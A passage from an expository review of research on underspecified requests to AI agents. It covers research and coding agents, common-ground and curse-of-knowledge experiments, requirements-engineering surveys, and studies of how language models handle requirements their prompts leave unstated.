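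The effect also varied widely between questions. One asked about the benefits and risks of inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after patients have their tonsils out. Without the reference to tonsils, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding from the lungs, and its score fell from 83 to 42. Another asked how methotrexate works in moderate-to-severe eczema. Removing "moderate-to-severe" didn't lower the answer's perfect score, because it discussed severe cases anyway. The answer to a question about sodium hydroxide and zeolite, a mineral, even scored higher when the question mentioned only "a base" and "a mineral adsorbent". These omissions did little or no harm because the agent's default happened to match what the original question meant.

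Wen and colleagues suggest that better research agents depend more on a complete question, since agents with higher scores generally lost more points when the question was incomplete. This is only weak evidence, because an agent with a higher score has more points to lose. On ResearchQA, all three agents lost between 60% and 65% of their original score. On ScholarQA-Bench, GPT-5.4 had the highest score on complete questions and lost the smallest share of it.

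### What the agents did about the gaps

Agents rarely asked the user anything. GPT-5.4 asked most often, in 13% to 18% of runs on questions with all the details removed, depending on the benchmark. The two models trained for research asked in at most 2% of such runs. When only the scope was missing, GPT-5.4 asked in 1.7% of runs on ResearchQA and never on the other two benchmarks.

Every agent, on every benchmark, failed to recognise a missing scope more often than a vague term. DR Tulu, for example, showed no sign of noticing the problem in 93% of ResearchQA runs with a missing scope and 84% of runs with vague terms. Vague terms are probably easier to notice because they appear in the question. A reader of a question about the trapping nets of "a fungus" will wonder which fungus, but a question about a drug's benefits and risks looks complete even if the user cared only about tonsil patients.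 The classification covered only the shortened questions, so it doesn't measure how often the same agents hedge when nothing is missing.

With all the details gone, the agents also jumped more often to another side of the topic and less often narrowed a search by adding conditions. Their last search was further in meaning from their first. They found more documents that earlier searches had not returned, but they did not take more of their new search terms from what they had found, and DR Tulu and Tongyi-DR took fewer. The extra reading did not give the searches a clearer direction, which makes sense if the missing detail was which patients the user had in mind, since no medical paper contains that.

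This experiment measures how much worse answers get when users leave requirements unstated. Each benchmark question had a complete version, which fixed in advance what a good answer would contain. When a user hasn't yet decided on a requirement, no complete version exists at the time of the first request. A researcher who doesn't yet know that tonsil patients are the interesting group may learn it from a broad report on the drug, and for that researcher a score of 42 would be too low. But as Wen and colleagues point out, a user who learns this way has to read a long report, work out what went wrong and start again.

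### Software specified one message at a time

Coding tools make a second attempt much easier, and developers often make one. *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws on 11,579 chat sessions, with almost 75,000 messages, from 899 developers who used Cursor and GitHub Copilot, assistants that work inside the code editor. The developers had installed a tool that exports their chats and had published the files along with their projects.

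A language model sorted the messages by purpose. Requests to build something new made up 5.9% of them, while requests to adjust existing or unfinished code made up 24.8%. In another 7.2%, the developer redirected the assistant because its output ran but did not do what the developer intended. Tang and colleagues call this pattern progressive specification, meaning that developers give their requirements over the course of the conversation rather than all at the start.

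The two larger figures are weaker evidence than they look. Someone builds a page once and may then change it for months, so adjustments would outnumber new work even if every request were complete. The 7.2% is closer to a count of failed first attempts, but it includes complaints that the assistant had ignored something the developer had already written down. One developer asked why the assistant was not following a file of preferences.

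Message length fits the idea of progressive specification better. Opening messages averaged 1,003 characters and later ones 499. A third of all messages had 50 characters or fewer, such as "Nope, still gray.", which makes no sense without the earlier conversation. Another 9% had more than 1,000 characters. Many long messages contained pasted error logs or background material, so they did not necessarily contain more decisions.

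However, the median session had only three messages, and 58% of sessions had three or fewer, which leaves little room for gradual refinement. Some of these short sessions probably continued earlier work, since developers often opened a new chat to continue the same task.

*Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by joining all the sessions that belonged to one piece of work. ("Vibe coding" is a popular name for building software mainly by talking to an agent.) The study started with the same 5,851 SWE-chat sessions that RealSWE used, added records from a company's private code, and produced 298 tasks. For each task, a language model read the whole conversation and listed the requirements that still applied at the end, citing the user messages that supported each one. In 87.6% of the tasks, the list drew on at least one message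 after the first.

The 87.6% figure applies to fairly large jobs, because Lu and colleagues kept only those that changed between 100 and 5,000 lines of code, not counting tests. Quick fixes would presumably need fewer follow-up messages. A single later message is also enough for a task to count toward the 87.6%, even if the opening message contained nearly everything.

A smaller experiment gives a better idea of how much the opening messages contained. The researchers had a model list the requirements again from only part of the conversation, then compared the result with a separate reference list based on the whole record and the finished code.

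| What the model could read | Requirements fully covered, 34 tasks with several sessions | Requirements fully covered, 20 tasks with one session |
|---|---|---|
| Opening message | 26% | 49% |
| First session | 54% | 78% |
| All sessions | 75% | 78% |

Even with the whole conversation, the model fully covered only 75% to 78% of the requirements, so that was the most this method could find. As a share of that maximum, the opening message supplied about a third of the requirements in tasks that ran over several sessions and a little over 60% in single-session tasks. Only about 14% of all the tasks ran over several sessions, so the 49% for single-session tasks is the better guide to ordinary work, although it rests on just 20 tasks.

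### Telling the two apart in a log

When a user first states a requirement in their fifth message, they may have had it in mind from the start or decided on it later, and it is usually impossible to tell which from the log. One developer in *Programming by Chat* wrote "sans tiret", French for "without a hyphen". They may have always disliked hyphens there, or not thought about it until they saw one.

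Some messages leave more for the agent to work out. In one of the tasks that Lu and colleagues reconstructed, a developer asked the agent to think harder about the page that lists a website's posts and what could be improved. The agent found a fault in the page numbering and suggested better links, translated text and page titles. The developer replied "fix them all". That reply turned the agent's suggestions into six requirements, and the finished work changed 185 lines of code. The opening request was sensible even though these requirements were still undecided. The developer could hardly have listed them beforehand, because the task was to find them.

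Lu and colleagues found that 33 of 40 later sessions from the longer tasks added to the requirements or changed them. A language model gave the sessions 76 labels describing their role, of which 37% were for new behaviour, 28% for changing or replacing an earlier requirement, and 18% for clarifying a condition. The replaced requirements resemble the alphabetical supplier list, because the user had stated something and later wanted something else. The exact percentages are unreliable, because a second model that labelled nine of the sessions gave exactly the same labels to only four, although it agreed that all nine contained new information about the requirements.

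Other late additions arise because the project changes during the conversation. One developer told the assistant, "I added a course_name field on the backend; update the frontend accordingly". No question at the start could have revealed this requirement, because the developer had not yet made the backend change.

If the developer had already decided about the hyphen but hadn't mentioned it, a fuller request or one question would have saved an attempt. If the developer hadn't yet decided, the first version was useful because it gave them something to object to, and advice to write better requests would not have helped.

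The logs also leave out people who never came back. A researcher who accepts a fluent report on the wrong patients does not rewrite the question, so the pairs Wen and colleagues collected would not include that failure. Their participants had also agreed to keep revising until they were satisfied, which busy people often won't do. In the chat sessions, a developer who stops after one message may have got what they wanted or given up. Lu and colleagues included only work that ended in saved code.

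None of the three studies asked users beforehand what they wanted on the points that came up later. In a future study, an assistant could draw up the likely questions, and researchers could record each user's answers before the agent starts and compare them with what the user requests after seeing the result. A request that matched the earlier answer would suggest that the user already had the requirement but hadn't stated it, while a firm correction after "I don't mind" would suggest that the user hadn't yet decided. Because the questions would prompt some users to decide, the study would also need a comparison group that isn't asked them.

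## Knowledge the user assumes is shared

Users leave some requirements out because they believe the agent already knows them, as with Maria's surname in the supplier request. How often they are right depends on what they base that belief on.

### Grounds for assuming that someone knows

Clark and Marshall (1981), in *Definite Reference and Mutual Knowledge*, asked what a speaker has to know before using a phrase such as "the movie showing at the Roxy tonight". Both people knowing which film is on isn't enough. In one of their stories, Ann and Bob read in the morning paper that the Roxy is showing one film, and they talk about it. The late edition corrects the listing to another film, and Bob sees the correction and circles it. Ann later sees the circled correction, but Bob doesn't know she has. If Ann now mentions the movie at the Roxy, Bob may think she means the film first listed. Requiring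 Bob to know what Ann knows doesn't solve the problem, because a slightly longer story can always create the same confusion one level up.

Clark and Marshall argued that people judge what knowledge they share from three main kinds of evidence: they belong to the same community, they are in the same surroundings, or they have already talked about the matter. This means they don't have to check endless layers of what each person knows the other knows before speaking. The table applies the three kinds of evidence to the supplier list.

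| Ground | With a colleague | With an agent starting a session with only its files and instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Same community | Everyone in the accounts team knows what "the quarterly list" is | The agent knows general accounting from its training, but the team's own habits only if a file records them |
| Same surroundings | Both are looking at the same spreadsheet | The agent can open the spreadsheet but may not have done so |
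| Same earlier conversation | Both remember agreeing on Monday to drop the dormant suppliers | The agent has no record of Monday unless someone wrote the decision down |

Shared community is a good basis for assuming that an agent knows general conventions, such as what an invoice is, but a poor basis for assuming it knows local facts. Fluent language makes the two easy to confuse. A person who talks easily about a firm's ledgers has usually worked there for a while and has probably met a colleague like Maria. An agent can talk just as easily about ledgers in its first minute, so users can't tell from its fluency whether it knows who she is.

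Clark and Marshall argue that two people can treat something in their surroundings as shared knowledge only if both are attending to it and each can assume that the other is. When a user types "fix this" while looking at an error in a browser, the user sees the error but the model doesn't. Some coding tools send the model the file open on the user's screen, which provides some of the missing shared context if the user knows what the tool sends.

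Users have strong reason to assume that an agent knows what was said earlier in the same session, although software may shorten a long session to a summary. This assumption usually fails in a new session, and the user may not notice because they remember both sessions. Tang and colleagues found that developers often opened a new chat to continue the same task.

A context file can carry a decision from one session to the next, but it can also give the agent information that the user doesn't know it has. Suppose a colleague has written in the file that lists should omit suppliers with no order in two years. The agent follows this rule, and the user, who has never seen it, receives a list with forty names missing.

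Omission works well when the speaker has an accurate record of what the listener knows. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) tested this with an AI assistant as the speaker, sending alerts to 114 people during a monitoring task. The researchers controlled what each person already knew. In their example, Alice has heard in advance about two problems with drones and Bob about only one, so the assistant can shorten their alerts differently. Participants could work out what the assistant left implicit. A user writing to an agent rarely has such a record and has to estimate what the agent knows.

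### How well people judge what others know

When people estimate what others would predict, they lean towards what they know themselves. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989) gave 51 business students financial reports on eight companies and asked them to predict each company's 1980 earnings. Other participants saw the same reports plus the actual earnings, and had to estimate the first group's average prediction. They needed to ignore the actual earnings, but on average their estimates were pulled towards those figures.

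The paper expresses this pull as a weight, *w*:

estimate = *w* × (what I know) + (1 − *w*) × (what the other person would think)

A person with a *w* of 0 ignores their private knowledge, while a person with a *w* of 1 assumes everyone has it. Suppose the first group had predicted earnings of $3.40 a share and the true figure was $3.66. An informed person with a *w* of 0.5 would guess the first group had predicted $3.53.

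One of the reports mentioned that an acquisition had reduced Diamond Shamrock's 1979 earnings by about 30 cents a share, and that the effect should be smaller in 1980. Earnings then rose by about 30 cents. A reader who knows this may notice the remark about the acquisition and think that anyone would have predicted the rise from it. Similarly, a user who knows that "suppliers_new_2" is the current list may find the name self-explanatory.

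The bias persisted even though participants earned a dollar for each estimate within 10% of the right answer. Camerer and colleagues concluded that incentives don't reduce it, but they had no unpaid group for comparison, so payment may have reduced the bias without eliminating it. Thirteen participants who were told the right answer after each company did no better overall than 19 who were not, but a modest improvement could easily go undetected in groups this small.

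When groups of nine traded assets whose value depended on the first group's predictions, the bias was about half as large as in individual estimates. This is probably because the less biased traders knew they were less biased and traded slightly more often, so others could learn from their bids. A user writing a request alone doesn't get this correction.

These participants estimated what other people would think, but they didn't have to get a message across. The best-known experiment in which people did is in Newton's 1990 Stanford dissertation, *The rocky road from actions to intentions*. People tapped the rhythm of a well-known song on a table while a listener, who heard only the knocking, tried to name it. According to a retelling in The Pastor's Workshop, *Tappers and Listeners*, the tappers chose from a list of 25 songs, and listeners named three of the 120 songs tapped, or 2.5%. The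 tappers, who could hear the melody in their heads, had expected listeners to name about half.

In *Speakers' Overestimation of Their Effectiveness* (Keysar and Henly, 2002), speakers read out ambiguous sentences such as "Angela killed the man with the gun", trying to convey one particular meaning, and then judged whether the listener had understood it. In *Egocentrism Over E-Mail* (Kruger, Epley and colleagues, 2005), some people e-mailed sarcastic and serious statements while others recorded them, and both groups predicted how often the other person would recognise the tone.

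| What the speaker tried to convey | Expected success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| A song, by tapping | about 50% | 2.5% |
| One meaning of an ambiguous sentence, by voice | 72% | 61% |
| A sarcastic or serious tone, by voice | about 78% | about 73% |
| A sarcastic or serious tone, by e-mail | about 78% | about 56% |

Newton's gap is so large because tapping removes nearly everything that identifies a song, and a typed request doesn't lose that much. The 11 points in Keysar and Henly's experiment are a more realistic guide to language, though even they come from sentences chosen for being ambiguous. The e-mail result is the most relevant to task requests. Readers did little better than the 50% they would have scored by guessing between sarcastic and serious, but the writers were about as confident as the people who had used their voices, because they had not allowed for the loss of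 tone of voice.

Knowing the listener well can make the bias worse. In an experiment in *The Closeness-Communication Bias* (Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues, 2011), people used ambiguous phrases to convey particular meanings to a stranger or to a friend or spouse. Speakers overestimated their success more with a friend or spouse. In another experiment, people followed instructions to move objects, some of which the person giving the instructions couldn't see. They were more likely to reach for an object that person couldn't have meant when the instructions came from a friend rather than a stranger. Savitsky and colleagues think that people watch for differences in knowledge with strangers and relax with friends.

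Later studies support the general finding, but the effect is sometimes smaller than first reported. In a well-known version by Birch and Bloom (2007), participants who knew where someone had hidden a violin were more likely to think that its owner, who didn't know, would look there. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014) ran seven larger experiments on the same question and estimated an effect less than half the original size. This is a reason not to treat any one figure as fixed, though it doesn't cast much doubt on the experiments in the table, which used different tasks.

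*The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (Lau, Geipel and colleagues, 2022) found that Mandarin speakers overestimated how well Americans understood what they said in Chinese, even after learning that the listeners knew no Chinese.

### From human listeners to agents

Writers on AI often cite experiments like these to explain why requests to agents leave so much out. The argument has four steps:

1. People overestimate how much a listener knows or has understood.
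2. They make the same mistake when the listener is an agent.
3. Because of this mistake, they leave out information that they would otherwise have written.
4. The agent neither finds the information nor asks for it, so the user gets the wrong result.

The experiments support the opening claim well for human listeners. It may also apply to agents, because the mistake arises in the speaker's head. A tapper hears the melody no matter who is listening, just as a user who knows which spreadsheet they mean will find its name clear no matter who reads it. The experiment with Mandarin speakers strengthens this case, because the illusion persisted even when speakers knew their listeners didn't understand Mandarin.

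But overestimation is the gap between how much users expect to be understood and how much they actually are, and both can change when the recipient is an agent. One user may think the agent needs everything spelled out, while another assumes it has read the whole company archive. The agent may also understand more than a colleague would. If users expect it to interpret 78% of their messages correctly and it manages 90%, they are underestimating it. None of the experiments above measured either expected or actual understanding for an agent.

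The findings about friends and strangers also don't settle which of the two an agent resembles. It is presumably a stranger on the first day, but after six months of daily use it may feel like a close colleague, even though it starts each session without the shared history that makes a colleague easy to talk to. If the closeness effect applies, users would leave out more as they came to trust the agent. Experience might also teach them to include more, since a user whose agent has twice written to the wrong Maria will probably start adding the surname. Camerer and colleagues' result on feedback doesn't rule this out, because their participants got one answer for each of eight different companies and never faced the same case twice.

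The evidence is weakest for the claim that people write less because they misjudge what the listener knows. The earnings estimators sent no message, Newton's tappers couldn't use words, and Keysar and Henly's speakers had to use the sentences they were given. None of them could have added the missing fact, so the results don't show that a more accurate speaker would have said more. Camerer and colleagues argue that people who think their expertise is widely shared see less need to pass it on. This is plausible, but users have other reasons for writing little. Typing takes effort, and someone who expects to correct a draft anyway may be happy to send one line.

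*The Human–VLA Communication Gap* (2026) comes closer to the situation of a user who can write as much as they like. A VLA (vision-language-action) model controls a robot using camera images and a written instruction. The researchers asked people to write instructions in any format and at any level of detail, and checked which actions, objects and destinations each instruction stated, left for the robot to work out from the scene, or omitted. They later gave the instructions to robot-control models, but they had deliberately presented the task as writing to another person. The instructions therefore show what people leave for a human to fill in, and the same people might have written more for a robot. A later section covers briefs that people wrote for both a colleague and an AI.

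Whether the omission leads to a wrong result depends on the agent. An agent can search a year of e-mail in seconds, which a new colleague couldn't, so it will recover some facts that the user wrongly thought it already had. It is less reliable at asking questions. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier analysis of chat logs in which humans were 15 times more likely than language models to ask follow-up questions. The research agents that Wen and colleagues tested in 2026 also rarely asked anything.

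More questions would help only if agents asked the right ones in enough of the runs. Huang and colleagues used their runs with complete requests to estimate how much clarification might have raised completion in the AM-Bench tasks. For requests with ambiguous context, the estimated gain was only 6.4 points, which would still leave completion far below the rate for complete requests. The gain was probably small partly because most agents carried on without asking.

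### What people pass on to a model

A more direct approach is to give people all the information and see how much of it they pass on to the model. In *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), hired annotators received test questions and chatted with a language model to help answer them. According to Laban and colleagues, the annotators in that study passed on the complete instruction only 34% of the time.

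The 34% figure shows that people omit things even when the full text is in front of them, so forgetting can't be the whole explanation. But it doesn't show that they thought the model already knew the rest. Participants had to answer a question, and someone stuck on one step of a physics problem can sensibly ask about that step alone. Others may have thought a detail irrelevant or not wanted to retype it. To separate these reasons, researchers would have to ask participants what they believed the model knew before it replied.

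A user who notices that a fact is missing can supply it later, but the model may still perform worse than if it had the fact from the start. Laban and colleagues split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. In one example, a question about how long it will take Jay to make 60 snowballs begins as "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" Later messages give how many he can make per hour and how fast they melt. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance fell from 90% with the whole instruction at the start to 65% when it arrived in pieces.

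The models often guessed at missing details, gave a full answer too early, and kept relying on it after the user had provided the correct information. Performance dropped even in two-message conversations. The tested models included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now well over a year old, and newer ones may recover better. Still, the result suggests that when a user wrongly assumes the model knows something, the answer can remain worse even after the user corrects the mistake.

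*Beyond the Prompt* (Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen, 2026) examined what developers tell an AI assistant during real work and how much they understand afterwards. Ten developers, averaging six and a half years of professional experience, used GitHub Copilot to extend a web application for tracking golf competitions. None had seen its roughly 67,000 lines of code before. They had up to two and a quarter hours to build a form for creating tournaments, in six steps. A document described the required behaviour, and 136 automated tests checked the result.

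The developers sent 380 usable prompts. Three language models helped draw up the categories and then sorted the prompts. A category counted only if at least two models agreed on it. The final scheme had 37 categories: 12 for what a prompt was about, 10 for the context it supplied, 7 for constraints and 8 for ways of steering the agent. Developers supplied context such as pasted error messages and test results.

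After each task, the developers explained how they had worked and how their solution functioned. Each developer received an understanding score out of 14, based on their explanations of the first two tasks. Qiao and colleagues split the developers at the median number of tests passed and at the median understanding score, then named the four resulting groups.

| Group | Developers | Tests passed (average) | Understanding (average) | What stood out in their prompts |
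|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watchful Directors | 4 | 104.5 | 10.8 | How the interface should behave (42.4% of prompts) |
| Hands-off Delegator | 1 | 112 | 0 | Pasted runtime errors (16.4%) |
| Close Steerer | 1 | 31 | 10 | Interface behaviour (51.6%) and pasted test results (25.8%) |
| Detail Specifiers | 4 | 43.5 | 8.5 | Data values, state and rules (30.0%) and the developer's own diagnosis (10.8%) |

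The Detail Specifiers wrote most about how the code should work, but on average they passed fewer than half as many tests as the Watchful Directors, who mainly described what the user of the application should see. The technical detail may have been a response to trouble rather than wasted effort, since a developer whose feature keeps failing has more reason to write about data values and possible causes. Qiao and colleagues didn't track the order of events, and they present the patterns as descriptions of this sample only. The split between the high-performing and low-performing halves also separates developers with similar results, including one who passed 67 tests and another who passed 65.

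Developers with high understanding spent 16 percentage points more of their session watching the agent work than those with low understanding. They also gave feedback or redirected the agent in 24.4% of their prompts, compared with 16.8%. Watching is relevant to shared knowledge because it is one way to find out what an agent has read and what it has missed. But the gap in watching time was only 5.5 points between developers who passed many tests and those who passed few. Only two people were grouped differently by understanding than by tests passed, so they account for the whole difference between the two gaps. Among the other eight, the Watchful Directors watched for 24.7% of the session and the Detail Specifiers for 11.3%. But these eight were either high or low on both measures, so we can't tell from them whether watching goes with understanding or with passing tests.

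The study coded what the developers put in their prompts but did not measure what they believed Copilot already knew. These developers also had unusually little to take for granted, because they had first seen the application that day and could consult or copy from a document describing the required behaviour. A developer who has maintained an application for ten years knows which parts are fragile and which customer depends on an odd date format, and may have forgotten that these things need to be stated.

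## Quality standards that go unstated

The users in the previous section left out facts because they thought the agent already had them. Users also leave out quality standards, usually without considering what the agent knows. For example, someone who wants a web page for collecting bank details takes for granted that the page will keep those details safe.

### A form that meets the request and still fails

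A functional requirement states what the result must do, such as "the form saves the supplier's new address". A quality requirement, which software engineers often call a non-functional requirement, states how well the result must do it. *Technical Debt and Waste in Non-Functional Requirements Documentation* (Robiolo, Scott and colleagues, 2019) lists the qualities in the international standard ISO 25010: functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, usability, reliability, security, maintainability and portability. An acceptance criterion is a check that the client and the builder agree on beforehand for deciding whether the result meets a requirement. For example, people can argue about whether a form meets the quality requirement "the form must be fast", so they might agree on the acceptance criterion "the page opens within two seconds on a phone".

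Suppose the user from the supplier example asks an agent, "Add a form to our website where suppliers can send us a new address or bank account, and save it in the supplier table." The agent builds the form, the user enters a test address, and the address appears in the table. The form does everything the request mentions, but it could still have all of these faults:

| Quality | Fault | Acceptance criterion that would catch it |
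|---|---|---|
| Security | Anyone who knows a supplier's number can replace its bank account | Nobody can change a supplier's record without logging in as that supplier |
| Security | The code pastes whatever a visitor types into a database command, so a visitor can add commands of their own | Text that looks like a database command ends up in the table as ordinary text |
| Accessibility | The boxes have no labels that a screen reader can read aloud | A blind person can complete the form with a keyboard and a screen reader |
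| Ease of maintenance | The list of countries is in four different files | Adding a country means changing one file |

The user's test would reveal none of them, because the user can see the screen, typed an ordinary address and had no reason to add a country.

Functional and quality requirements overlap. "Suppliers must log in first" describes something the form does, but its purpose is security. Robiolo and colleagues count every requirement that does not specify functional behaviour as a quality requirement. The user probably wasn't thinking in either category. They mentioned saving the address because that was the job, and left out logging in because every similar form they had used required it.

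### Why clients don't mention them

Requirements engineering is the work of finding out what a software client wants and writing it down. Researchers in the field call what a client knows but doesn't pass on "tacit knowledge". Gervasi, Gacitua and colleagues, in *Unpacking tacit knowledge for requirements engineering*, point out that leaving such knowledge unstated works only if people share an understanding of it.

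*Unknown knowns* (2011) describes several reasons clients may not share what they know. Some withhold it deliberately, for personal advantage. Others don't realise that it's valuable, try to explain it and can't, or don't realise that they know it. In the form example, a user may not mention that one supplier's bookkeeper is blind, because they see no connection with the form. They may want the page to "look like us" but be unable to say what that involves. And they may never have consciously thought that a stranger shouldn't be able to redirect a supplier's payments, although they certainly believe it.

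A good interviewer can bring out some of this knowledge. Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi (2016) found that in interviews between requirements analysts and customers, an ambiguous remark often helped the analyst discover tacit knowledge. If a client asks for a "simple" form, the analyst may ask who it should be simple for and learn that most suppliers will fill it in on a phone. Analysts also miss many of these opportunities. In *Interview review*, Ferrari and Gnesi (2018) found that going back over such interviews revealed a considerable number of ambiguities that had gone unnoticed.

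This method works only when the request contains an unclear word. The request for a supplier form has no vague word about security that would prompt a question, just as Wen and colleagues' research questions have no vague word that would point to the missing scope.

Professionals overlook quality requirements too. Robiolo and colleagues cite interviews with 14 developers in two organisations, both of which put functional requirements first. *The State-of-Practice in Requirements Elicitation* (2021) cites 17 interviews about agile development, in which teams work in short cycles and rely on frequent feedback. One difficulty that emerged was identifying the quality requirements.

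### What practitioners report

The largest body of evidence on missing requirements comes from NaPiRE (Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering), a series of international surveys of people working on software projects. In *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering*, Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues (2016) analysed the 2014/15 round, which had complete answers from 228 companies in ten countries. Each company's representative chose the five most critical problems from a list of 21, ranked them, and said which of the five had been a major cause of project failure.

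| Problem | Companies that chose it | Ranked it first | Blamed it for project failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete or hidden requirements | 109 (48%) | 34 | 43 |
| Poor communication between the team and the customer | 93 (41%) | 36 | 45 |
| Changing goals, processes or requirements | 76 (33%) | 23 | 39 |
| Requirements too abstract | 76 (33%) | 10 | 28 |
| Not enough time | 72 (32%) | 16 | 24 |

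Companies chose incomplete or hidden requirements most often, but slightly more companies ranked poor communication with the customer first and blamed it for a failure. Of the companies that chose incomplete or hidden requirements, 39% blamed them for a failure. The share was 48% for poor communication and 51% for changing goals.

The survey doesn't show how many of the hidden requirements were quality standards. Its list of 21 problems had a separate entry for unclear or unmeasurable non-functional requirements, but that entry did not reach the top ten. This could mean such requirements cause less trouble, or that companies don't notice a missing standard until much later. The sample was also uneven, because the researchers chose whom to invite and almost a third of the companies were in Brazil.

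The respondents also blamed the people collecting the requirements, whose weak qualifications and lack of experience were the two causes they gave most often for incomplete or hidden requirements. *Preventing Incomplete/Hidden Requirements* (2016) examined the same problem using only the Austrian and Brazilian data. According to Méndez Fernández and colleagues, the common causes there also included missing knowledge of the client's field and unclear business needs.

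The 2018 round provides more direct evidence about quality standards. Respondents said which qualities were particularly important in their current project and which they explicitly considered in their requirements documents. Robiolo and colleagues analysed 398 responses and report that 30.9% of all respondents called maintainability important but didn't document it, and 20.1% did the same for security. The last column below, calculated from their counts, gives the share among only those who called the quality important.

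| Quality | Called it particularly important | Of these, did not document it |
|---|---|---|
| Usability | 255 | 38% |
| Reliability | 239 | 51% |
| Performance | 233 | 39% |
| Maintainability | 228 | 54% |
| Security | 205 | 39% |
| Compatibility | 169 | 41% |
| Safety | 107 | 64% |
| Portability | 77 | 60% |

Across all eight qualities, respondents had left an important quality out of their requirements documents 46% of the time. These were professionals with a documentation process, so people typing a quick request to an agent probably leave out more. However, an omitted quality may still appear in a company-wide rule or an automated test, and the survey doesn't show whether the finished software fell short.

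### Standards that clients notice only when something breaks them

Users can state some quality standards as soon as someone asks. Our user knows that most suppliers will open the form on a phone and that some read only French, so asking "Which devices and languages should the form support?" would get a useful answer.

Users think of other standards only when a result breaks them. If the agent asks about usability requirements, the user will probably say "just the usual". But if the Tab key in the finished form moves the cursor from the name box to the account number and then back to the postcode, the user will object within seconds, even though they had never thought about the order of the boxes.

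If a user requests a form without saying that the Tab key should follow the order on the screen, that is usually still a requirement, since the user would have said yes if asked. But even a small form raises hundreds of such questions, and neither the user nor the agent knows beforehand which ones are worth asking.

For standards like this, showing the user a draft works better than asking about everything, but a draft helps only if the user can see the fault. The user will notice the jumping Tab key on first use, while a list of countries repeated in four files causes trouble only when someone has to change it, perhaps a year later. A security hole may go unnoticed until someone exploits it, so security needs an exact question or an acceptance criterion before the form goes live.

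### How often models meet standards nobody stated

Whether an unstated standard causes a problem depends on what the agent does by default. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models meet requirements that their instructions leave out. They studied reusable prompts, which a developer writes once and a product sends to the model with every customer's message. One example is a travel adviser whose prompt asks for a friendly tone and forbids taking bookings but doesn't mention visas, so the model may or may not warn a customer who needs one.

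The study covered three tasks, each with 20 requirements: explaining code to a learner, giving travel advice, and writing product descriptions for a shop. The researchers took some requirements from published prompts and had a language model suggest others, either by listing what could go wrong or by looking for errors in the output of smaller models. They kept those that at least one of three people marked as important. Three quarters of the final 60 concerned content, such as weather warnings in travel advice, and the rest concerned style or format. The requirements are therefore broader than the qualities in ISO 25010, but a client would take many of them for granted.

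Each prompt stated 10 of its task's 20 requirements, and the researchers varied the selection so that each requirement appeared in half of the prompts. A short program or a language model then checked each output against all 20. A person who reviewed 1,095 of these verdicts agreed with 95.6% of them on average.

The main experiment used Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini. Leaving a requirement out lowered the share of outputs that met it by an average of 22.6 percentage points, and by as much as 93.1. But for 41.1% of the combinations of unstated requirement, model and prompt, more than 98% of outputs met the requirement anyway.

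The 41.1% figure counts only the cases in which a model met an unstated requirement almost every time, so the share of outputs that met one must be higher. On two additional tasks, health advice and lesson planning, models met unstated requirements almost every time in 25.1% of cases, but on average 59.5% of outputs met an unstated requirement, compared with 83.6% when the prompt stated it.

Models guessed some kinds of requirement much more reliably than others:

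| Kind of requirement | Cases in which models almost always met it unstated |
|---|---|
| Format | 70.7% |
| Content | 39.9% |
| Style | 32.0% |
| Applies to every output | 53.2% |
| Applies only under certain conditions | 22.9% |
| Came from published prompts | 65.2% |
| Came from brainstorming | 40.0% |
| Came from errors in model output | 21.5% |

The last figure is low partly because the researchers found those requirements by looking for things that models had missed. The figure for conditional requirements is more informative. Models often put a summary at the start without being told, but they are less likely to include a visa warning that only some travellers need. Developers rarely wrote down such conditions either, and only 14.3% of the requirements from published prompts were conditional. Most of what developers wrote was what the models would have done anyway, and they seldom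 covered the cases where models most needed instructions.

### When the prompt or the model changes

A model that met an unstated requirement with one prompt did not necessarily meet it with another. The share of outputs that met an unstated requirement had a standard deviation of 8.9 percentage points across prompts, more than twice the figure for stated requirements. Some of the variation in stated requirements came from conflicts, such as a prompt that asks for an explanation beginners can follow and also for details of every software library. After the researchers removed conflicting requirements, the standard deviation fell to 0.8 points for stated requirements but stayed between 7 and 8 for unstated ones.

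Defaults also changed when companies updated their models. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. Most updates improved the results or made little difference, but accuracy fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. After one GPT-4o update between May and August 2024, the model was 48% less likely to produce skimmable text with the same prompt.

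Writing down every requirement also made models less reliable at following them. When a prompt contained one requirement, the models met it 98.7% of the time. With 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. Conflicts between requirements explain only part of the drop. For example, GPT-4o became 81.3% less likely to use analogies and examples, although Yang and colleagues saw no obvious conflict with the other requirements.

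Even so, models generally met requirements stated in a long list more often than unstated ones. In the two additional tasks, models met 78.5% of requirements when the prompt stated 19 requirements, while the average for unstated requirements was 59.5%. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from separate experiments.

Yang and colleagues also tested automatic ways to choose which requirements to state. One program searched for the best selection, leaving out requirements that the model met by default or that distracted it. Accuracy rose by 3.8%, and the prompts became 41% to 45% shorter. They also tested this on a coding agent, using a published prompt with 25 rules for building websites. A fairly small model met only 44% of the rules with the full prompt and 47% with a version less than a third as long. The small gain might not hold for a stronger agent, but the experiment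 shows that an agent can fail to meet a standard even when the prompt states it.

### What applies to a single request

Yang and colleagues consider underspecification less serious for ordinary users than for developers, because a user usually needs one satisfactory response, while a developer's prompt has to work for every customer. Someone who asks an agent for one product description can read it and request changes, and doesn't need to know how the same prompt would perform with 200 other products.

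A single request to an agent can also produce something that many people use. The supplier form, for example, has to work for every supplier. This makes the user more like the developer of the travel adviser than someone asking a chatbot a question. The form's conditional requirements include what should happen when a supplier has no postcode, is based in a country missing from the list, or has an apostrophe in its name.

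Yang and colleagues give a formula for how many examples someone has to inspect to find a missing requirement:

N = log(1 − p) / log(1 − r × v × n)

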